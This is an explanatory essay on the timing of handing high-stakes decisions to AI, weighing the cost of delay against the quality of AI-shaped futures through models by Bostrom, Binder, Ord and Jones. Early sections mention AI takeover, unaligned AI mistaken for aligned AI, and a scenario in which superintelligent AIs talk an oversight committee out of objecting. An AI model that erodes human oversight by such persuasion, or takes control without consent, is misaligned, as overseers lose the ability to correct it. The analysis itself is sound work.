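# Whether to Hand the Future to AI Now or Later: The Quality of AI-Shaped Futures Against the Amount of Value Produced

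## The choice, and the argument for waiting

Handing the future to AI means letting AI systems make most of the high-stakes decisions that people and their institutions make today, such as how to govern, when to go to war, which dangerous technologies to allow, and what to do with the resources of space. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this should ever happen. A separate dispute is about when it should happen. Handing over control early would bring the benefits of advanced AI sooner, but waiting would leave more time to find out which systems deserve control. That could matter a great deal if the values of the first systems in control shape everything afterwards.

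*AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans across the board) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concludes that in many of the cases he models, it is best to build highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. People can therefore delay building powerful AI, handing decisions to it, or both. The argument for waiting concerns the handover of decisions, which people can put off by slowing the building or by holding back finished systems.

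### What would count as a handover

In a handover, AI systems take over most high-stakes decisions from humans, with human consent, either all at once or gradually. The pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) describes three routes to a handover in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The first is gradual delegation, in which AI systems take on one decision after another because they make each one better, much as young people come to run a society without anyone deciding to put them in charge. The second is political rights, in which states give a say to digital minds (minds that run on computers). If these minds came to exist in vast numbers, as they could, ordinary majority rule would leave them with nearly every decision. The third is a bargain, in which parties who disagree about morality agree to let AI decide because each is confident that a good enough reasoner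 would agree with it. Even the gradual route has identifiable steps, such as a state giving AI control of its legal system.

In a takeover, AI systems gain the same control without human consent. Consent doesn't determine what the systems then do with that control. People could knowingly hand the future to a system with poor values. They could also hand it to an unaligned AI that they mistook for an aligned one. An aligned AI tries to do what the humans it serves want, while an unaligned AI has aims that differ from those of the humans who built it.

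*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) separates handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position where the systems could seize control if they turned hostile. They hand over decisions when they let the systems decide, officially or in practice. A company whose AI helps run its network security and designs its own successor has handed over trust, even if a human still signs every policy. Kokotajlo expects powerful actors to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. If he is right, people could believe they are waiting while already running most of the risk of AI takeover.

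An adviser differs from a ruler in that people can refuse advice, but this distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Kokotajlo takes an example from a fictional scenario in which an oversight committee formally commands an army of superintelligent AIs. The AIs negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterparts, and the committee doesn't object because every time it objected before, the AIs patiently explained why it was wrong. A commenter on Kokotajlo's draft went further, arguing that a president who makes all his own decisions, but bases them on briefings written by an AI, is already close to the committee's position. A workable test is probably whether the humans can still judge the advice independently and whether they ever reject it.

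A handover can also leave the largest questions to humans. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes AI systems that do virtually all the work of building safer successors and managing outside dangers, while humans keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the rest of the reachable universe. Under that plan, AI would make many high-stakes decisions early, but people could still postpone the choice of values, where the argument for waiting is strongest.

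### Amount and quality

In this argument, a future's value is its amount multiplied by its quality. Amount covers the resources the future uses, how long it uses them, and how many minds live in it. Quality is the value the future gets from its resources, as a share of the most it could get from them. A galaxy full of machinery that benefits nobody has a very large amount but a quality near zero. If the minds in a future suffer, its quality can be negative, and a larger amount then makes the future worse.

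Suppose one civilisation starts promptly and reaches 5% quality, while another starts a century late and reaches 50%. Both can use their resources until the same date, a billion years from now. The late start loses one century out of a billion years, or one ten-millionth of the amount. The late future is worth 0.5 × 0.9999999, or 0.49999995 of the best possible, and the prompt one is worth 0.05, so waiting is better by almost exactly ten to one. The long horizon hardly matters, since the late start comes out ahead as long as the prompt future would last more than about 111 years. The result depends on the gap between 5% and 50%, and on the assumption that waiting secures it.

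The percentages depend on what "best achievable" means. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, sets the top of the scale at the 99.99th percentile of how well humanity's future could go. A "near-best" future has at least 90% of that value and a "mostly-great" one at least 50%, so the late civilisation in the example only just counts as mostly great.

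MacAskill uses the scale to compare preventing catastrophe with improving the future humanity gets if it avoids one. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and the future that follows has an expected quality of 10%. He says these figures are close to his own views. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Raising quality to 100% without changing the risk would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Nobody knows how to do either, and MacAskill regards doubt about whether anyone can raise quality as the strongest objection to his approach.

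### The argument in four premises

The case for waiting runs as follows.

1. A delay loses little of the amount.
2. AI-shaped futures differ greatly in quality.
3. The values in charge at handover last.
4. Waiting makes a better choice likely enough.

Therefore people should wait until the next year's gain no longer covers its cost.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) provides the classic support for premise 1. It argues that immense value is lost while reachable resources in space go unused, and that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of over ten million years. The middle premises make the choice of system matter. AI Impacts, a research group, published a short argument for care over speed that doesn't depend on extinction risk. The group argues that there are many possible AI futures, that today's systems shape the next ones, and that different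 starting directions probably lead to different outcomes. If a poor start corrected itself within a few generations, there would be little reason to delay for the sake of a good one.

Premise 4 is a claim about odds, and we can use the century example to work out how high they must be. Suppose waiting leads to the 50% future only one time in ten, and otherwise to the same 5% future as a prompt start. Expected quality after the wait is then 9.5%, nearly double that of a prompt start. Waiting remains the better choice unless the century carries at least about a 47% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the future and that an earlier handover would have prevented. If waiting leads to the better future only one time in fifty, expected quality is 5.9%, and about a 15% chance of such a catastrophe is enough to cancel the gain. Small odds of a better choice can therefore justify a long wait,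 but only in a fairly safe world, and this calculation leaves out any chance that waiting makes the choice worse.

The conclusion contains a stopping rule. Let *g* be the proportion by which one more year of waiting raises the expected quality of the handover. Let *h* be the background hazard, the yearly chance, while people wait, of a catastrophe that an earlier handover would have prevented. Let *T* be the number of years the future has left. Waiting another year pays roughly as long as

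*g* > *h* + 1/*T*

With a billion years left, 1/*T* is a billionth, which is negligible, so nearly all the expected loss from waiting comes from the background hazard. If expected quality is 20% and rises by one percentage point a year, *g* is 5%, well above a hazard of 0.2% a year, so waiting is still worthwhile. Once quality has reached 50% and rises by only a tenth of a point a year, *g* has fallen to 0.2% and the wait should end. Binder (2021) reached a rule of this form in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work). In Bostrom's summary, the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent. The rule assumes that gains shrink smoothly. If understanding comes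 in jumps, a year without progress may come just before a large gain, and stopping then would be a mistake.

Waiting also has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. People who keep control can usually still hand it over later, but they may be unable to get it back once they do. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists slowing the intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid AI progress, as one way to keep options open.

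Every premise has opponents:

- Premise 1, that delay costs little, misses the point for anyone whose main concern is people alive now, because Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which advanced AI might prevent.
- Premise 2, that AI-shaped futures differ greatly, is doubtful on what Moorhouse and MacAskill call the "easy eutopia" view (they reject it), on which a wide range of futures would come out close to the best.
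- Premise 3, that values last, conflicts with the expectation of Bentham's Bulldog that values will drift dramatically over long periods unless somebody deliberately locks them in.
- Premise 4, that waiting improves the choice, looks weak to those who, like Bentham's Bulldog, doubt that humans in control would think hard about what is best or act on the answer.

*Losing the Future*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite extreme from easy eutopia. It predicts that a future shaped by superintelligence would probably be empty, with the energy of the stars harvested but nobody made happy by it. If that forecast is right, the difference in quality between a bad handover and a good one is nearly as large as it could be.

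### Two moral views, two kinds of advice

Total utilitarianism is the view that an outcome is as good as the sum of well-being in it, whoever has it. On this view, a happy life that begins in a million years counts as much as one under way now. On the person-affecting view, only the well-being of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, and creating extra happy people does not by itself make the world better. Most of the value in the argument for waiting comes from people who will exist only if things go a certain way. A total utilitarian includes all of these people in the sum, but someone who holds the person-affecting view leaves most of them out.

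The total utilitarian and person-affecting views can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an AI that could end ageing is ready today. Launching it now carries a 10% chance of killing everyone and leaving nothing of value behind, and thirty more years of safety work would cut that chance to 5%. A total utilitarian would wait, because losing thirty years out of a billion matters far less than a gain of five percentage points in the chance of having that future. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would launch now, because at 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.9 billion people would die during the wait, more than a fifth of the world's present population. Someone alive today has a 90% chance of reaching the cure if the AI is launched now, but only about a 74% chance on average if it is delayed, since that person must both live through the thirty years and survive the launch. If launching now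 carried a 40% risk of killing everyone, the person-affecting view would also favour waiting.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that when speed and safety conflict, total utilitarians should always choose safety, while person-affecting utilitarians have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. His case for speed depended on some people now alive surviving long enough to benefit. If none of them could, nobody would gain centuries of life from a faster launch, and each living person would lose about forty years of life on average in an extinction, a disaster roughly as large as poverty or disease.

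Few people hold either view in its pure form. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* analyzes only the person-affecting side, but its author told a critic in the discussion under the online posting that he would not argue that this stance is the correct one. He thought it might still deserve a place in a more complex view, or as a caucus in a "moral parliament" where several theories each have a share of the votes.

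### By whose standard

Any estimate of a future's quality depends on a standard of value, and people disagree about where that standard comes from. A moral realist holds that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so humans and AI systems can both be wrong about how good a future is. A subjectivist holds that the standard comes from the values of whoever is judging. MacAskill thinks most of the discussion can be translated between realist and antirealist terms. Where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can think of "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". Bentham's Bulldog offers subjectivists a blunter reading, in which the right values are whatever theirs are.

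The same future can score very differently under the two subjectivist readings. Someone who has never thought about animal minds might rate a future with huge amounts of unnoticed animal suffering as perfect by their present values, but be appalled by it after reflection.

For a moral realist, an AI with aims its builders never chose could be closer to the truth than they were. A good successor is an AI, aligned or not, whose control of the future people could endorse on reflection, and it need not share the values people have today. For a subjectivist, a future loses value simply by departing from one's own reflective values, which makes a low score for strange AI aims easier to defend. It also makes "a better choice" in premise 4 ambiguous, since two people may score the same future at 60% and 10% even after both have reflected. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, if there are no moral facts,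 AI should follow a parliament of the theories people would hold after reflection. In one illustration, total utilitarians hold half the seats and supporters of a person-affecting view hold nearly a third. The members would still disagree about the thirty-year wait and would have to bargain over it.

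## What a delay costs the long-run future

The first premise in the case for waiting is that a delay loses little of the amount of value produced, but the first half of Bostrom's 2003 paper looks like a case for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Computers powered by all the supercluster's stars could therefore run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ lives a second. If we doubt that computers can have experiences and count only biological people, at ten billion per star, the loss still exceeds ten trillion lives a second.

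The loss from a delay can be enormous and still be a small part of the total. At 10³⁸ lives a century, a billion years would hold 10⁴⁵ lives. One percent of that is 10⁴³ lives, as many as ten million years of delay would lose. Bostrom's exchange rate between existential risk and delay is based on this kind of arithmetic. Galaxies last billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

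Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss if humanity never expands into space. Bostrom used it only for the loss from expanding late, which he argued is very small compared with the loss from never expanding. His comparison assumes that a catastrophe would leave the resources in space unused, and the researcher Matthew Barnett objects that an AI takeover might not.

### Galaxies out of reach

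Waiting also permanently reduces how much of the universe we can reach. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal that leaves Earth today will reach the nearer galaxies but never the farthest ones. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the present limit at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that the region within it, which he calls the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies.

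The radius of this region shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a hundred million years about 2%. The loss becomes large only after about a billion years, when it reaches roughly 20%. In about 150 billion years, a civilisation that had never left home would have only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group. These proportions barely change for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster.

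Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the quality of what our civilisation does in each galaxy by even one part in 5 billion. The same proportional improvement in spacecraft speed, or in the chance of surviving to launch, would also justify the delay. Ord (2020) uses the same fraction in *The precipice* to reject "a grand strategy of haste".

Stars also burn fuel while people wait. Bostrom's paper opens with suns "heating empty rooms", and his estimate of the lives lost per second assumes that this energy is gone for good. But Ord notes that stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their whole lives, whereas matter falling towards a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass. If a later civilisation could harvest energy that way, the lost starlight would hardly matter. It might even put off most of its computing for more than a trillion years, because erasing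 information takes less energy in a colder universe. Many of the lives that Bostrom counts as lost would then be lived later. This strategy of waiting is speculative. Ord treats it as an upper bound, and other researchers have questioned whether it would help.

The figure of one part in 5 billion depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion keeps a constant density. Current measurements agree with that model to within about 10%. If the expansion were not accelerating, galaxies would not move out of reach, and a delay would lose even less. If dark energy were growing denser, the future could be much shorter and a delay could lose a larger share of it. A delay could also lose more if other civilisations settled part of the region before we arrived. Bostrom admits that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that this won't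 happen.

Even so, one part in 5 billion probably overstates the physical loss from delaying a handover. Ord's figure is for a delay in setting out into space, and people could launch spacecraft before giving AI systems control of the most important decisions.

### Arriving late and aiming better

The value of making the future better grows with the length of the future, but the value of bringing it forward does not. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord pictures history as a curve whose height is the value that humanity produces per year. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An advancement moves the curve to the left, so everything happens earlier, and a delay moves it to the right. An enhancement raises the curve by some percentage for as long as humanity lasts.

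Let *v*₀ be the yearly value today, *v*ₑ the yearly value at the end, *v̄* the average in between, and τ the number of years humanity has left. If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the Sun burning out, then approximately:

- a delay of *d* years loses (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d*
- an enhancement of 1% gains 0.01 × *v̄* × τ

The length of the future affects the value of a permanent improvement but not the loss from a delay. Suppose yearly value soon rises from 1 to 1,000 and stays there for a billion years. Delaying that rise by ten years loses just under 10,000 units. A permanent 1% improvement gains ten billion units, about a million times as much. If the future lasted ten times as long, the improvement would be worth ten times as much, but the loss from the delay would be the same.

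A delay may not reduce the value of the future if progress itself brings about humanity's end. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of a technology that leads to human extinction soon after its discovery. A delay then postpones extinction along with everything else, so humanity gains a few extra years at its present level of value.

An improvement counts as an enhancement only if it lasts and would never have come about otherwise. Ord considers this a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements. He thinks the proposals that best meet it involve lock-in, where values that improve before some date stay improved afterwards. The claim that a delay loses relatively little value therefore depends partly on the third premise, that the values in charge at handover last. In the example above, a 1% improvement that lasts for only a thousand years is worth about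 the same as ten years of delay. If poor values would be corrected within a few centuries anyway, waiting a decade for a 1% improvement would lose more value than it gained.

### How much better a later handover has to be

A simple rule can estimate the loss from a delay of any length. The rule is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the work discussed here. Let *q*₀ be the expected quality of a handover today and *q*₁ the expected quality of a handover *d* years from now. Let λ be the share of reachable resources lost with each year of waiting, and let *r* be the yearly background hazard, which the earlier stopping rule called *h*.

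The chance of getting through the wait is exp(−*rd*), and the share of resources still in reach at the end is exp(−λ*d*). Waiting therefore has an expected value of *q*₁ × exp(−(λ + *r*)*d*), compared with *q*₀ for handing over at once. It pays if

*q*₁/*q*₀ > exp((λ + *r*)*d*)

If λ is Ord's one part in 5 billion, a ten-year wait with no background hazard requires quality to rise by one part in 500 million. A handover that would score 20% today would need to score 20.00000004%. With the same λ and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the required rise is about 1%, which takes 20% to 20.2%. With a hazard of 1% a year, it is about 10.5%, which takes 20% to 22.1%.

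The table shows how much quality would have to rise, proportionally, to make up for waits of different lengths. Its second row uses an estimate cited in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). Based on the long-run record, the estimate is that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity with extinction less than once in 870,000 years.

| Background hazard per year | Wait of 1 year | Wait of 10 years | Wait of 100 years |
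|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00000002% | 0.0000002% | 0.000002% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 172% |

The long-run value lost by waiting depends mostly on the yearly risk of catastrophe and very little on the galaxies that move out of reach. Even the upper bound on natural risk is more than 5,000 times the fraction of galaxies lost each year, and a yearly risk of 0.1% is five million times that fraction.

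Estimates of the hazard are very rough. MacAskill's figure of a 20% chance of catastrophe this century is equivalent to about 0.22% a year over a hundred years, and at that rate a ten-year wait needs a gain of about 2.3% to break even. But only part of his 20% belongs in *r*, which covers only the danger that a handover would remove. This includes the risk of an engineered pandemic that a capable AI would have stopped. If a handover would remove only half of some danger, only that half counts. The risk that the handover itself goes wrong is excluded because it already lowers *q*₀.

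### When to stop

In Binder's 2021 model, humanity achieves its full potential if a superintelligent system is aligned and dies out if it is not. The chance of success at any date is the chance that humanity has survived until then, multiplied by the chance that a system built on that date is aligned.

By the stopping rule, the wait should end when the proportional yearly rise in the chance of alignment falls to the hazard. Binder supposes that the chance of misalignment falls by a steady fraction *s* each year. When that chance is *x*, a year's work adds *s* × *x* to the chance of alignment, which stands at 1 − *x*. Setting the proportional gain equal to the hazard gives the risk at which people should go ahead:

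*x* = *r*/(*r* + *s*)

With a hazard of 0.1% a year and a misalignment risk that falls by 10% a year, people should hand over to AI once the risk is down to about 1%. If the risk were 50% today, that would take about 39 years. With a hazard of 1%, they should hand over at a risk of about 9%, after about 17 years. But if safety work cut the risk by only 1% a year while the hazard was also 1%, they should accept the 50% risk and hand over today. So a high hazard shortens the best wait, and slow safety research can shorten it even more.

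Binder also worries about a government that counts only the danger to itself, not to humanity. A state that fears nuclear war would use a larger hazard in the formula and so accept a larger risk. He infers that publishing a safety technique could do harm if it made the system safe enough to tempt such a government but not safe enough for everyone else. But in his model the risk keeps falling even without the technique, so the government would eventually reach its threshold anyway. Publication would do harm only if someone more careful could have used the extra time to intervene.

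### When waiting is dangerous

A constant risk of extinction, however small, eventually makes extinction certain. Binder concludes that if the risk never falls below some minimum, people should eventually deploy the AI system no matter how dangerous it is. People must therefore be able to end any delay. Suppose a ten-year pause has a 2% chance of becoming a permanent ban, and a permanent ban would lose nearly all the value of the future. That chance alone reduces the expected total by about 2%, which is ten million times the loss from galaxies that become unreachable in the same decade.

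The total risk may also depend on how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that concern for long-term survival should usually favour faster progress. In their basic model, the yearly hazard depends on the world's level of technology. Suppose the hazard is 0.5% a year during a stage when many people can engineer pathogens and defences are still weak. If the world passes through this stage in twenty years, the total risk is about 9.5%, and if it takes forty years, the risk is about 18%. Faster progress raises the risk over the next decade because the dangerous stage starts sooner, but the stage also ends sooner.

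They illustrate the point with a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. If the world were set back like this enough times, a catastrophe would presumably become inevitable.

None of this helps unless advanced technology eventually makes the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to think it could. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. If that effect is strong enough and governments choose policy well, the hazard rises and then falls as technology advances.

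In their basic model, faster technology speeds up everything that affects the hazard by the same amount. But if protective policies and tools improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of technology, faster technology can raise the total risk, and in one of their examples it reduces the chance of survival to zero. They also consider dangers that come from developing something new. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, speeding up the whole series doesn't change the total risk. A handover seems closer to such an experiment than to a period that stays dangerous for as long as it lasts, except that the risk of a handover can fall while people study it. The argument for speed therefore applies much less to delaying only the handover, while work on vaccines and pathogen detection continues, than to freezing all technology.

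A hazard could also persist after the handover. High existential risk also shrinks the value of the centuries ahead, according to a summary of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. If a hazard of 0.1% a year continued forever, the future would last a thousand years on average, not a billion. A ten-year wait would then use up about 1% of it, even if an earlier handover would not have prevented any catastrophe. The claim that a delay loses almost none of the future's value therefore depends on the present danger being temporary.

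### Rivals who will not wait

The option to wait before handing the future to AI is worth much less to a government or company if a rival can hand it over first. Under the theory of real options, which economists use to decide when to make an investment that can't be undone, delay is normally better when uncertainty is high. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China are instead accelerating their investment in AI, despite acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. He models their behaviour as a pre-emption game, in which each player has a reason to move before the other.

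If a rival might hand over first, the value lost by waiting depends mainly on how bad the rival's choice would be. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and each year there is also a 5% chance that a rival hands over to its own AI. If the rival's handover would be as good as ours would be today, a ten-year wait has to improve the quality of our handover by only about 1.3% to be worthwhile. The required gain rises to about 34% if the rival's handover would be half as good, and to about 67% if it would be worth nothing. The rival would hand over first in nearly 40% of cases over the ten years, so this risk can easily outweigh every other loss from waiting.

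Two rivals who each believe that the other's system would be half as good as their own will both hurry. They can't both be right if a single standard of quality applies. A subjectivist could say that both are right, each by their own standard, which makes it harder to persuade them not to race. An agreement between them, of the kind the AI Futures Project recommends to the American and Chinese governments, would remove the extra loss from delay for as long as it held.

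### Discounting the future

Bostrom's rule for weighing risk against delay also assumes that a good life counts equally whenever it happens. If people instead discount future value by a fixed percentage each year, that percentage is added to λ and *r* in the rule. A discount rate of 1% a year then raises the gain needed to justify waiting by exactly as much as a hazard of 1% a year. With a 1% discount rate and a 0.1% hazard, a ten-year wait needs a gain of about 11.6%. With a 3% discount rate and the same hazard, it needs about 36%.

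Bostrom says that his conclusion could hold under some discounting. The ten-million-year figure, however, fails at a constant rate of 1% a year, because value a thousand years away then counts for less than one 20,000th as much as the same value today. At that rate, a 1% gain in the value of the future would justify only about one year of delay.

Ord sets discounting aside. Economists discount money because people can invest it and because those who receive it later will probably be richer, but neither reason applies to well-being itself. Some people also prefer benefits sooner simply because they come sooner, but Ord cites experiments in which that preference largely disappears when the benefits go to other people, such as future generations. The chance that humanity won't survive is a good reason to give the future less weight. However, *r* in the rule above already covers the dangers that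 an earlier handover would remove, so discounting for them would count them twice.

Many economists discount anyway, which affects the conclusions they draw from their models. *The AI Dilemma* describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which people choose how long to leave an AI switched on. While it runs, the economy grows unusually fast, but each year carries some risk of extinction. Jones assumes constant discounting, so he gives growth over the next few decades far more weight relative to the distant future than Ord would. Even someone who rejects discounting may care about those decades, because many people alive today will die in them.

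## What a delay costs people alive today

More than 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay, even if the delay barely reduced the value of the long-run future. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence makes the fullest case for moving sooner on behalf of those people. He deliberately leaves out future generations, and says that the later work meant to cover them might never get done. His models concern the launch of superintelligence, which could happen without a handover, so they support an early handover only if people can't get the benefits without one.

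### A risky operation

Bostrom thinks developing AI is more like surgery for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day, but those chances add up over a few months. Surgery could kill him at once, but if it works he gains years of better health. He might wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not for long. On this view, everyone alive today is in a similar position, because they will all die within decades if nothing changes.

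The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would cure ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

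(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

That limit depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If AI medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good. Commenters on the paper also questioned the assumptions that everyone would get the treatment and that death is the worst result of a failed launch. If only 1% of people got the treatment, average remaining life after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the limit would fall to about 25%. If people instead survived a failed launch and lived 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after a success would be good, the limit would be about 49%.

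### The best time to launch

People can also launch later, when the system is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, each person has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch and a one-in-1,400 chance each year after a successful launch. As in Binder's model, safety work cuts the risk of launching by the same fraction every year. The table shows how long people should wait to maximize their average lifespan.

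| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

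(The paper prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A commenter who rebuilt the model found that the figure should be about 31.4.)

A single rule produces all these waits. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after it. Let *k* be the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, which is 0.105 for a cut of 10% a year. Setting the gain from a little more waiting equal to its cost in deaths gives the risk at which people should launch:

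*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

This is close to Binder's rule, but with people's ordinary chance of dying in place of the background hazard. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%, compared with the 1% that Binder's rule gave for a hazard of 0.1%.

Under this rule, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. With no progress, *P* is 97%, the limit from the simplest model, so people should launch at once at almost any risk because waiting gains them nothing. If safety work halves the risk every year, *P* is only about 3%, but the risk falls to that level within a few years. The longest waits come with slow but steady progress from a high starting risk. If the risk is 99% and never falls, people should never launch, because the risk stays above the 97% limit.

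### Impatience, better lives and caution

Discounting future years favors a longer wait in this model, because most of the benefit lies centuries away while the risk of dying in the launch is immediate. At 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth about 33 years at full value, and 40 more years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching therefore falls from 97% to about 44%. In Bostrom's tables, someone who faces a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should launch at once if they don't discount future years but wait 29 years if they do.

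The prospect of a better life after the launch favours launching sooner. If life became twice as good, that person should again launch at once, even with the 3% discount rate. But once life after the launch is long and good enough, people mainly care about surviving to enjoy it, and even making it a thousand times better hardly changes the best date. If the improvement is very large, discounting can even favour speed, because impatient people lose more by putting off a much better life.

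Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by giving extra years less weight in a life that is already long. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch then rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. Even after this longer wait, the risk that the launch kills everyone is still about 21%. He also models safety work that speeds up once researchers have the finished system, and bases his advice to pause briefly before deployment on this model.

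### Growth against extinction

Higher incomes, like longer lives, are a reason to accept risk. In the simplest case in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by about 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. How long people should leave it running depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If each doubling is worth the same as the last, which economists call log utility, people would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 50-fold rise in consumption. Jones calls this result surprising in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute.

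The reasoning behind that figure is fairly simple. People should keep using the AI as long as

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, they should stop when that multiple reaches ten. Suppose it is six today. Under log utility it rises by one whenever consumption grows 2.7-fold, so it reaches ten after consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk by then is about 33%.

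If each doubling is instead worth half as much as the one before, the multiple reaches ten once consumption has grown by 57%. People switch the AI off at that point, after four and a half years and a total risk of about 4%. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a reply to Jones, argues that measured preferences lie about halfway between these two cases. With the same starting figures, that implies a total risk of about 8%.

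According to Bostrom's summary of the model, people would accept much more total risk if AI also lowered mortality. A rich person may have little use for more consumption but still want to live longer, and a lower risk of dying from illness directly offsets a higher risk of dying in a catastrophe. So growth alone justifies little risk unless preferences are close to log utility, and the case for speed depends mostly on medicine.

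The high value people put on their lives also supports spending more on safety. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* notes that American agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more. At that value, removing a one-percentage-point risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 20% and safety work halves it every year instead of cutting it by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years, but life expectancy rises from about 1,120 years to 1,270. Existing people gain far more from this faster safety progress than from any change in the launch date.

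### One point of risk a year

Matthew Barnett argues against a long pause by counting lives. About 68 million people would die in each year of a pause, so a ten-year pause would lose about 680 million lives, or about 8% of humanity, if advanced AI would have saved them. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 82 million people alive today in expectation. A ten-year pause that achieved only that would lose about eight times as many lives as it saved.

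To break even, each year of pause must cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, which is 68 million deaths per year of delay divided by the 8.2 billion people alive. *Guys I might be an e/acc* (e/acc is a movement for faster technology) makes a similar calculation for a ten-year pause that cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. That is only half a point a year, so the pause causes about 200 million extra deaths in expectation. A total utilitarian facing a background hazard of 0.1% a year would keep waiting as long as each further year cut the risk by about a tenth of a point.

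The one-point rule depends on AI medicine preventing practically every death. If it prevented half of them, half a point a year would be enough. The rule also counts a death at 90 the same as a death at nine, which makes sense only if both people would otherwise have lived for centuries. If AI medicine would instead give each person about ten more years, someone who died during the pause would lose ten years because of the pause, while the average person would lose about fifty to extinction. The break-even point would then fall below 0.2 points a year. A slow rollout matters less than one might expect, because even if treatments took ten years to reach people after the launch, a pause would still push that date back by its full length.

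Barnett's death rate also shows that the timing model overstates the harm of a short wait. If everyone had a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, about 200 million people would die annually. The real number is roughly a third of that, because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, using the real death rate in the same rule lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 7%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to about ten years.

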